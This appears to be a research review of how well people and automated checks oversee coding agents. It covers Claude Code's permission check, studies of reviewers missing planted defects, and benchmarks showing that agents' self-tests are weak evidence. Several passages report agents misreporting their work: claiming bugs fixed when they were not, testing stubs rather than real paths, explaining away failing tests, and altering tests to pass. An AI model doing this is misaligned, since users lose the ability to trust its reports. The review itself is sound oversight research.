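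Under the current consent rules, a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough unless the message also names the branch, the line of work that the agent would overwrite. An approval normally covers one action. The documentation doesn't state how much these rules have reduced the error. The default model has also changed since March, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the 17% figure may no longer describe the check that people use.

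A person should have the most to add when the agent is mistaken about what the user consented to. Only the user knows whether "clean up" was meant to include the shared history, just as only the developer knew whether the refund limit applied to the total. Anthropic's experiment could not measure this advantage, because its commands were clearly dangerous and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. The figure of 6 extra catches in 116 may therefore understate what users who read the prompt could contribute when the danger depends on what they meant.

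### How far the comparison carries

The testers' situation could have biased the result in either direction. They may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. It's also unclear how closely they resembled Claude Code users, since Anthropic's article mostly calls them professional testers but a chart caption calls them developers.

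Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether everyone catches about one in seven or a careful minority catches nearly all of them while the rest catch none. In the second case, the average would be a poor guide to how a particular user performs, and a careful user might lose protection by handing approval to the check. Anthropic acknowledged in its March article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

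Anthropic also doesn't report a false positive rate for the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false positive rate from March makes it unlikely that auto mode did so well just by blocking a lot, but that figure comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own staff.

The vendor collected the data, but Anthropic commissioned the study, chose what to publish and used the result to justify a change to its product. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted in August 2026 that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he noted that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attacks through planted instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested the check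 on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed most of the dangerous actions. The paper attributes this result to its workload, which differed from Anthropic's.

I still expect the main finding to hold in a better study. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that only unusually careful users would close it.

Anthropic's other comparison, from real use, is harder to interpret. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, on accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of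 flagged auto mode sessions. There was a gap at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what proportion of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the manual sessions would include about 6 with serious harm and the auto mode sessions about 7, which would reverse the ranking. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates differed this much, but we can't rule it out from the published percentages.

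Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing high-stakes work by hand. If they followed that advice, manual sessions would have involved live databases more often and carried a greater risk of serious damage, even if manual approval worked just as well as auto mode.

### Keeping a person for the high-stakes actions

Since its March article, Anthropic has advised people to review changes to high-stakes production systems by hand. The article describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on those systems, and the current documentation also warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety.

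This advice fits the experiment's results only if people review those actions much more carefully than the testers did. Switching back to manual approval doesn't ensure that, because a user who does so for an afternoon's work on a live system will again see many prompts, most of them harmless.

In Claude Code, a user can write an ask-rule for particular commands, such as those that publish code, and the harness will then request approval for them even in auto mode. Users therefore don't have to choose between approving actions constantly and relying on an automated reviewer they may have little or no control over, a choice that *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found in many commercial agents.

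But a rule that tells the agent to ask first only postpones the decision. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the agent then asked them about actions that overreached, they approved two thirds. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to review every action, although its members felt just as much in control.

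An ask-rule helps only if the user finds out something the prompt doesn't show. Before approving `make clean`, they could open the file that defines what it deletes. Before a database change, they could check which database the command will reach and whether a recent backup exists. A deny-rule is better for actions the user already knows should never happen, because it blocks matching commands in every mode without a prompt. Telling the agent "don't push" in conversation is less reliable. The check treats such a message as a reason to block, but the instruction can disappear when the harness summarises a long session.

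## Can a reviewer find a hidden fault in finished code?

Every action in the refund example was permitted, so somebody had to examine the finished code to find the fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether people can do this in *Looks Fine to Me*. They planted silent defects in a coding agent's work. Participants fixed 28 of 71 (39%) and were usually confident about the ones they missed. Reviewers of human-written code do only somewhat better in comparable experiments, so most of the difficulty probably comes from the faults being hidden rather than from an agent having written the code.

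### Six small tasks

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions of the sort a gym's booking software might need. The researchers decided in advance what code the agent would deliver. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained a silent defect, and in two it failed visibly, with a comment that pointed to the problem.

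Participants had to run a set of automatic checks and get a pass before handing in each task. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but the instructions warned that a pass covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, reread the requirements and question the agent. The silent defects all passed the checks. (There were 71 rather than 72 because one participant did nothing on their last task.)

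| Task | Planted silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merges classes when one starts just as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Uses the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
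| Put waiting members in order | Uses the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again during the final sort | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Work out what each member owes | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The defect in the first task is a single extra character, `<=` where the code needs `<`. It merges a class that runs from 9 to 10 with one that runs from 10 to 11. Eleven of the 12 participants missed it, yet the group's average confidence was above 4.

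Participants' confidence was generally a poor guide to whether they had fixed the silent defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. It would have been much higher with six more defects like the billing one, and much lower with six more like the class-merging one.

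### What it took to catch the billing defect

In the billing task, approved charges add to what a member owes, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The agent's code handled a refund as if it were a cancellation, so it skipped the amount. Here are some tests that a participant might have tried, with invented amounts:

| Input | Right answer | Agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
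| $40 approved, $25 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

The test with a cancelled charge checks a real requirement, and the code passes because it handles cancellations correctly. But only a test with a refund exposes the defect. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal it. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code and noticing that it never subtracts the refund.

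Three quarters of the participants fixed this defect, the highest share for any task, although they spent the least time on it (6.1 minutes on average). One likely reason is that anyone who thought of testing a refund would have known immediately what it should do to the balance. In the class-merging task, participants had to realise that back-to-back classes were a special case before they could test one.

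These participants also had a written list of requirements to test against. The developer in the refund example had no such list and would have had to think of trying two refunds on one order.

### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, test inputs and recorded actions to work out how far each review got. The 43 misses break down as follows:

- In 6, the participant relied on the required checks alone.
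- In 23, they did more, but only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" the code.
- In 5, they investigated a specific risk, but not the one that had gone wrong.
- In 5, they produced output that revealed the defect and didn't realise what it meant.
- In 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In about two thirds of the misses, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Few of these participants skipped checking altogether. Most did something that felt like checking but could easily have given the same result whether or not the code was right. One copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, which left the agent to decide what the edge cases were.

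Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had evidence that revealed it, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two other defects without a targeted test. Thinking of the right test case was a much bigger obstacle than interpreting the result. One participant noticed that the supplied example for the tags task never mixed capital and small letters, tried mixing them, and saw the code fail.

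These counts are approximate. In the records, a participant who read the code carefully and thought about refunds without typing anything may look like someone who barely checked. The researchers also had to interpret the participants' messages, and a second person who classified a sample of them agreed with the original classification 75% of the time.

### What went with success

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into fixing the defect and testing the new version, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to find the missed defects. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking but doesn't prove it.

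Beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is what one would expect. People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at finding defects, which is a reason to doubt that developers learn to supervise agents just by using them.

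Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether a review had succeeded than their confidence was. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. However, they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough. Eye tracking and heart-rate measurements did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

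Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of the experiment and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three tasks. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. One participant who had failed a task they thought they had done well suspected that there "might be a trap in the questions".

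Practice may explain some of this improvement. But if the feedback caused it, the first-round rate of 28% is a better guide to ordinary work than the overall 39%, because developers rarely find out which silent defects they approved.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they had completed a task with correct code in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful, but a single success makes them relax again.

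The other results don't fit this explanation well. Participants fixed 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their alertness had worn off, the rate after a correct task should have fallen back to about that level, but it was only 9.1%. That rate is based on 11 cases from six people. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, and chance could account for much of it.

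### How far this carries to real work

The tasks were short, and the researchers controlled the agent and chose the defects it delivered. The participants' average age was 25, and most rated their Python as intermediate. They didn't own the code and would never have to maintain it or explain a failure to a customer. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

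Developers at work may therefore do better, especially on systems they know well. But they also face difficulties that the experiment left out. Real changes often span several files, the requirements are rarely complete, and no one reminds developers before each task that the automatic checks cover only the basics. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences matters most.

### What working developers do instead of reading everything

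Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete (a priori control), although some accepted the default settings. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into pieces they could test separately (co-planning). One developer sometimes wrote the central piece of code himself when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the main problem.

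The developers rarely monitored the agent while it worked. Most never made a point of looking at its reasoning, and the others only glanced at it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. When they caught a mistake, redirecting the agent often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The researchers suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small. On production software, a run typically took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Longer runs give people more to watch but also make watching more tedious, so it isn't clear that monitoring has become more common since.

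The remaining form of oversight was post hoc review, which the developers discussed more than any other. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. The interviews also revealed four shortcuts for reviewing finished work.

**Reading the plan instead of the code** fails if the agent departs from the plan. One developer had seen agents make an important technical decision and then contradict it hours later. Reading the plan also fails if the agent follows a plan that is wrong or ambiguous, as in the refund example.

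**Treating passing tests as proof** assumes that the tests cover everything that matters and that their expected results are correct. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests, but that is a very demanding condition. Every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the automatic checks. Tests that the agent writes for itself raise further problems.

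Developers skimmed function names, summaries of the changes and the agent's reasons for them, and one asked for diagrams of how data moved through the program. This is enough only if serious faults are visible without a close reading. Skimming can reveal a missing file or a function nobody needs, but it is unlikely to reveal an extra `=` in a comparison.

**Trusting the agent with unfamiliar code.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit" to him. This shortcut assumes that the agent is reliable where the reviewer can't judge its work, but the reviewer's lack of knowledge doesn't make the agent more accurate. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing agents can catch an occasional slip by one of them, but not a misunderstanding they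 share, and two agents could easily misread the refund request in the same way.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much code agents produce. But interviews with 17 people can't show how common the shortcuts are or how often they cause reviewers to miss a fault.

### Explanations can make reviewers surer without making them better

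Skimming often means reading the agent's explanation of the code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested on a smaller scale how well explanations work. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. The programmers judged whether each assertion correctly described what the function did.

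Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

One of the functions, like the one in Lahiri's example, returns the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. An incorrect assertion in the study requires [1, 1] instead, because it keeps the repeat from the first list. The assertion looks plausible, and a reader would probably have to work through a list with a repeated number to notice the problem.

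Some of the assertions came with a plain-English comment, but overall the comments didn't make people's judgments more accurate. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgments than accurate ones, and they raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions and comments, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But the finding about people may still hold when a newer model does make one. The assertions were only a line or two long, so the volume of code can't explain why people missed the errors.

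### Code the reviewer didn't write

A programmer who writes a function by hand knows which alternatives they rejected and which parts they were unsure about, but a developer who receives the function from an agent has to reconstruct this from the code. One developer in the Microsoft interviews compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. Another just wanted to change a font size and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the agent's code was organised.

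Reviewers of a colleague's code have the same problem, but they can ask the colleague, who will usually remember the reasons for the code and still be responsible for it next month. With an agent's pull request, there may be no such person. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries about these pull requests. Most of what respondents wanted had little to do with whether AI had written the code. They wanted a limited scope, reasons that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged.

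When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt". A correct change can still carry a lot of this debt, because the reviewer has no quick way to confirm that it is correct. However, the survey records what people said they would do, and the Microsoft interviews show how readily developers take shortcuts under pressure.

### Every revision reopens the review

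When a reviewer asks the agent to fix a problem, the agent may change other parts of the code as well. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they therefore felt they had to review everything again after each revision. For a 300-line change that goes through three revisions, the reviewer would read 1,200 lines, including the first review.

Version control helps somewhat by showing exactly which lines differ between two versions, but an unchanged line can behave differently once the code around it has changed. Suppose the developer in the refund example notices the fault and has the agent count earlier refunds toward the limit. The limit now works, but the code still treats a missing amount as a request for a full refund. If staff have already refunded $60 of a $100 order and then press "refund" without entering an amount, the program refuses because it reads this as a request for another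 $100, although the customer could still receive $40. A reviewer who read only the new lines would miss this.

The best available figure for the effort of repeated review is fairly modest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations and reports that people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so this is one extra round in about every five conversations. The figure doesn't measure how much code, if any, people reread between rounds. Reviewers who face a growing number of pull requests have an obvious reason to skip the second full reading.

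### How well do people review human-written code?

The highest detection rates come from old studies of formal inspection, a more demanding kind of review that Fagan set out in 1976. Reviewers followed a strict procedure and met to go through the code together. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites an early study of an IBM system in which inspection found 82% of all the defects eventually found. Inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with 8 for unit tests, which test small pieces of a program separately. The total excludes defects that nobody found, so the true detection rate was probably lower.

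*Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews caught between 31% and 93% of defects across many studies, with a median of around 60%. These figures are historical, and most teams now use a lighter process in which a reviewer reads the diff alone and leaves comments.

In newer experiments with this lighter kind of review, people caught about half of the planted defects. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues gave 106 people a code change made up of five short files with two defects, without telling them about the defects. One was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. The other was a missing instruction that made the program overcharge for shipping to the UK. Fifty-two people found the discount defect and 50 found the shipping defect, but only 26 found both, and 30 found neither. In *Deep Learning-based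 Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs and found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Starting from a review written by ChatGPT did not raise that figure.

The 39% for agent-written code comes from a stricter test than the other figures. Dissanayake and colleagues counted a success only if the participant fixed the defect, while reviewers in the other experiments just had to point it out. Participants recognised 32 of the 71 silent defects, or 45%, which is close to the 47% and 49% in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment. The defects and participants differed, so agent-written code could still be somewhat harder to review. But the results suggest that we shouldn't expect one person reading a small change to find much more than half of the defects, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

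The order of the files can affect whether reviewers find a defect. Participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment found the discount defect 34 times out of 56 when its file came first and 18 times out of 50 when it came last. The order made no clear difference for the shipping defect. Most participants didn't think the file's position had affected them.

What reviewers look for can matter even more. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review code with two security flaws and told them to assume that all tests passed. The code wrote sensitive information to a log and protected passwords with an outdated method. Of those given no further instructions, 3% found the logging flaw and 21% found the password flaw. Of those told to look for security problems, 46% found the logging flaw and 61% found the password flaw. Also giving reviewers a security checklist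 made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the code.

A simple instruction therefore helped people find flaws that many of them could recognise. But somebody has to know which kind of problem to mention. The instruction "Check what happens when an order has several refunds" would probably have led a reviewer to the fault in the refund code, and a developer who had thought of it could have put it in the original request.

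## What does it show when the agent's own tests pass?

Developers who don't read all of an agent's code often rely on its tests instead. The best available measurement suggests that a passing self-test is very weak evidence that the work is right. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gave ten coding agents a series of programming assignments and compared the agents' own test results with hidden tests. The agents finished 73.8% of the assignments with a passing self-test. Only 52.7% of those passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all assignments, including those where the self-test failed or the agent ran none.

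A self-test can still be good evidence when the right answer comes from something other than the agent's reading of the request, such as a bug report.

### Ten agents and 263 stages

FeatureArc is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Its 73 tasks come from the histories of 53 open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each task follows one feature through the stages in which developers originally extended it, for a total of 263 stages. In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds one that also waits for the job to finish, and the third lets jobs use uploaded files.

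At each stage the agent received written requirements, including the exact names and error messages the code had to use. It had up to four hours and could run any tests it liked. It then built the next stage on its own code, without learning whether the previous stage had passed the hidden tests. Those tests came from the projects themselves, and the researchers had confirmed that they failed on the original developers' code from before each stage and passed on their code from after it.

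Four of the models were American (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7) and six were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Doubao 2.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, Hunyuan 4 Preview, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8). GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code. The researchers work at Tencent, which makes Hunyuan, but the result about self-tests doesn't depend on how the models ranked.

"Self-test" here means the last test command the agent ran in a stage, which could include the project's existing tests. Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, but its self-test results barely predicted whether a stage would pass the hidden tests. Its stages passed 68.6% of the time after a passing self-test and 68.1% after a failing one. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 54.5% and 46.4%. Easy stages could distort such comparisons, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents that worked on the same stage. On average,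 52.9% passed the hidden tests after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one.

A stage failed if the agent's code failed a single hidden test of the new behaviour. In 18.1% of the failed stages, the tests wouldn't compile with the agent's code, often because the agent had left out a required name or changed a required format. A user might have found the code from some of those stages usable, so self-tests may be a somewhat better guide in ordinary work than they were here. But most of the missing names were in the written requirements, and an agent that tested against those requirements should have noticed the omissions.

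### How much a pass changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change our confidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if the work is right ÷ chance of a pass if it is wrong)

When a stage passes the agent's own tests, the probability that it is right rises from 50.4% to 52.7%. The odds rise from about 1.02 to about 1.11, a factor of about 1.1.

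The same percentages also show why the effect is so small. For every 1,000 stages, they imply roughly these numbers:

| | Self-test passed | Self-test failed, unclear or not run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work right | 389 | 115 | 504 |
| Work wrong | 349 | 147 | 496 |
| Total | 738 | 262 | 1,000 |

The agent's self-test passed 77% of the correct stages, but it also passed 70% of the wrong ones, which it should have caught. A pass was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely for a correct stage as for a wrong one, so it is weak evidence that the work is correct.

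For comparison, a test written by somebody who understands the requirements and hasn't seen the agent's work might pass 95% of right stages and 20% of wrong ones. A pass would then multiply the odds that a stage is right by 4.75, from 1.02 to about 4.8, which raises the chance from 50% to 83%. These error rates are invented, and real tests written by others can be much worse.

More self-tests don't necessarily help. If passing each of two tests multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 1.1, passing both multiplies them by 1.21 only if the tests' mistakes are unrelated. In the refund example, the agent's tests were based on the same misreading, so passing a second test added almost no evidence.

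How often a passing self-test is right also depends on how often the agent's work is right. When an agent had failed the previous stage, a passing self-test was right only 24.5% of the time. Only 22.6% of all stages that followed a failed one passed the hidden tests, so a passing self-test still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-tests are least reliable at that point, but the tests were about as informative as before, and the work was much more likely to be wrong.

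The coverage of an agent's own tests was more informative than their results. Among agents working on the same stage, those whose own tests exercised every acceptance criterion passed the hidden tests 50.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for those whose tests exercised only some. This gap of about 12 percentage points compares with a gap of 5 between agents whose own tests passed and those whose tests didn't.

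Agents also made poor use of failing tests. They ended 367 stages with a failing self-test, and in 321 of these they attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an existing problem. They could have checked the second explanation by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but did so in only 23 cases. Some of the explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

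### Does testing help the agent anyway?

The calculation above concerns what a person can learn from the final result. Testing may still have helped the agent earlier in the run. If an agent fixed every fault its tests could detect, all its runs would end with a pass. A person would then learn nothing from the final pass, even though testing had improved the code.

To find out whether testing improves the code, researchers need to vary how much testing agents do. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, as part of a study of 5,000 runs by six models. The models worked on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects.

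In 3,000 of the runs, the agents decided for themselves whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems, though it created new test files for only 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created test files for 97.6%. The comparison shows that a model could do well while rarely writing test files, but it doesn't show that testing is useless, because these models differ in many other ways.

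Much of the agents' test code also only displayed results, without comparing them with expected answers. In the test files of the five models that regularly wrote such files, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 print statements that displayed values and 8,796 assertions, which do make that comparison. That is about five print statements for every assertion.

A script that only prints values can help the agent find out what its code does, but it will finish without an error whether the values are right or wrong. The agent has to judge them using the same understanding that produced the code. A developer who later opens the file may find no expected answers to check.

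In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues told two models to write new test files and two others not to. (Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model processes, and users typically pay by the token.)

| Model | Instruction | Solved before, of 500 | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
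| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in problems solved was statistically significant. The change in Gemini's token use could also be due to chance, but the other three changes in token use are clear. GPT-5.2 used more tokens when asked for more tests but didn't solve more problems. Kimi used about half as many input tokens without test files and solved slightly fewer problems.

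Writing tests may still have helped somewhat. Both models that stopped writing test files solved fewer problems, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi. The experiment removed only new test files, so the agents could still run the projects' existing tests and try out short commands. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may write better tests.

### The test repeats the misreading

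An agent can miss a fault without cheating if its code and its test share the same misreading, as in the refund example. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, an engineering term for two parts that fail together because they share a cause. Some agents also alter tests or write code just to satisfy them, which is a separate problem.

FeatureArc suggests this happens often. In 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion, the self-test passed and no failed stage came just before. The cause was wrong logic or a misread specification in 54.4% of these stages, and a missed case or unfinished work in another 24.3%. The requirements weren't especially obscure. In a sample of 60 conflicts between a passing self-test and the hidden tests, the written requirements stated the correct behaviour in 34 and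 implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code.

*REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that failed because the agent made a wrong assumption. The agent was changing how Django, a framework for building websites, labels compressed files for download. Django gets a file's compression type from Python, and the agent assumed that Python would return "Z" for files ending in ".Z". Python actually returns "compress", so the fix didn't work. The paper doesn't show a self-test for this patch. A test that supplied "Z" directly would have passed, but one that gave Django an actual ".Z" file would have failed because Python would have returned "compress".

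*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) shows that faulty code can weaken the tests a model writes after it. The experiment used short, faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and excluded those whose faults were too obvious. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

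Writing the tests from the description alone helped considerably, but they still missed three quarters of the faults. A model that cannot see the code cannot copy its mistakes, but it may still misread the description in the same way as whoever wrote the code, or fail to think of the right case to test.

An agent can revise its code and tests repeatedly and still end up with wrong code that passes wrong tests. The system in *TDD-Agent* (2026) uses test results to revise both together. In most of its failed cases, the final code passed the system's own tests but failed the hidden tests. Once the code passes its own tests, the system has no failing result from which to detect the error.

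### The test takes a different route from the user

A test can have the right expected answer and still check the wrong code. In the refund task, an agent might test a new refund function directly while the button staff press still calls the old one. The test would pass, but staff would see no change.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, found this kind of problem in most of the failures they examined. Their benchmark has 61 tasks, each starting with a rough request that a simulated user gradually extends. In the main setting, the user also reports failures, and the agent gets up to two chances per stage to correct them. Twelve models attempted every task in Claude Code, and 263 of the 732 runs failed.

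The researchers then read the records of all 263. In 198 of them (75.3%), the agent had either left out a relevant check of the user's path or checked a helper, stub or proxy instead. The user's path is the way a person or another program reaches the feature, such as a command or a web page. A helper is internal code that does part of the work, while a stub or proxy stands in for the real thing.

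In one of these cases, Tencent's Hy4-Preview tested an internal merge routine, and the test passed. But the live endpoint, the address other programs use to reach the feature, still behaved as before.

The 75.3% is a share of failed runs only, and it combines missing checks with misdirected ones. Feng and colleagues assigned each failure a main cause separately, most often wrong behaviour or code that would not build or run, so the figure doesn't mean that poor checking caused three quarters of the failures. Without the same count for the 469 successful runs, we also can't tell how much checking the user's path improves the chance of success.

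Of 733 stages that failed at first and then received a failure report, only 113 (15.4%) became fully correct within two revisions. Poor checking may partly explain why agents made such limited use of the reports. An agent that repairs a helper and tests only that helper can easily conclude, mistakenly, that it has dealt with the user's complaint.

Developers also deliberately use mocks, which are simple substitutes for real components. A fake payment system that accepts every refund, for example, lets a test run quickly without moving money. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million changes from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. Many of those mocks may have been appropriate, but a test that uses a fake payment system can pass even if the real one rejects the agent's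 requests.

### The test would have passed before the fix

When an agent repairs a bug, a test that passes on both the old and the new code gives no evidence that the bug is gone. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often this happens. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 repair tasks and recorded the checks it made after it began to edit the code. They then reran each check on the original faulty code, the agent's code at the time of the check, and the developers' fix.

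Of 2,548 passing checks that could be compared, 46.0% provided no evidence about the reported bug. This isn't alarming in itself, because a careful programmer also runs old tests to make sure that a repair hasn't broken anything else, and those tests should pass both before and after. More worryingly, in 23.8% of the ordinary runs, the agent submitted its repair when all its passing checks were of this kind.

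Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, found two examples in public records of agent runs, one involving Django and the other Sphinx, a tool for writing software manuals. In both, the agent wrote a script that simulated the behaviour it was supposed to repair, saw the simulation succeed and submitted a patch that did not meet the real requirement. When Gao ran the same scripts on the original faulty code, they passed there too.

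Xu and Wu also tried telling the agent whenever a passing check would have passed on the faulty code as well. This reduced the share of runs that ended without relevant evidence by 7.8 percentage points, compared with a general reminder to think about the evidence. The improvement was smaller than the 10 points they had set in advance as the threshold for practical importance, and the agent didn't repair detectably more bugs. With another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, telling the agent had no detectable benefit over the reminder.

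### The pass proves less than the agent concludes

Sometimes an agent draws too broad a conclusion from a test that checks something real. Gao's clearest example is another Django bug. Programs often hold text briefly before displaying it, and a "flush" command makes them send it out immediately. In one part of Django, this command did nothing. The project's test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether any flush had happened.

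An agent using Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the code so that every write caused a flush, but left the flush command itself broken. The test passed because the writes had triggered flushes, and the agent reported the bug as fixed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the command ran, the test failed. The patch also introduced a crash on outputs that accept text but can't flush.

In this case, the test came from the project, not the agent. The mistake was to treat evidence that a flush happened as proof that the flush command works. An agent can make the same mistake with its own tests, and so can a person who sees only that a test with "flush" in its name has passed.

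Gao also tested how well two models interpret records of software checks. All 122 usable answers gave the correct verdict, but 16 misstated the facts behind it and another 11 claimed more than the models had been authorised to conclude. In a separate repair run, an agent claimed to have fixed the bug even though its edit had stopped two sets of tests from starting. Gao mostly used small models and selected cases that illustrated particular problems, so these results don't show how often stronger agents make such mistakes.

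### When self-testing helps

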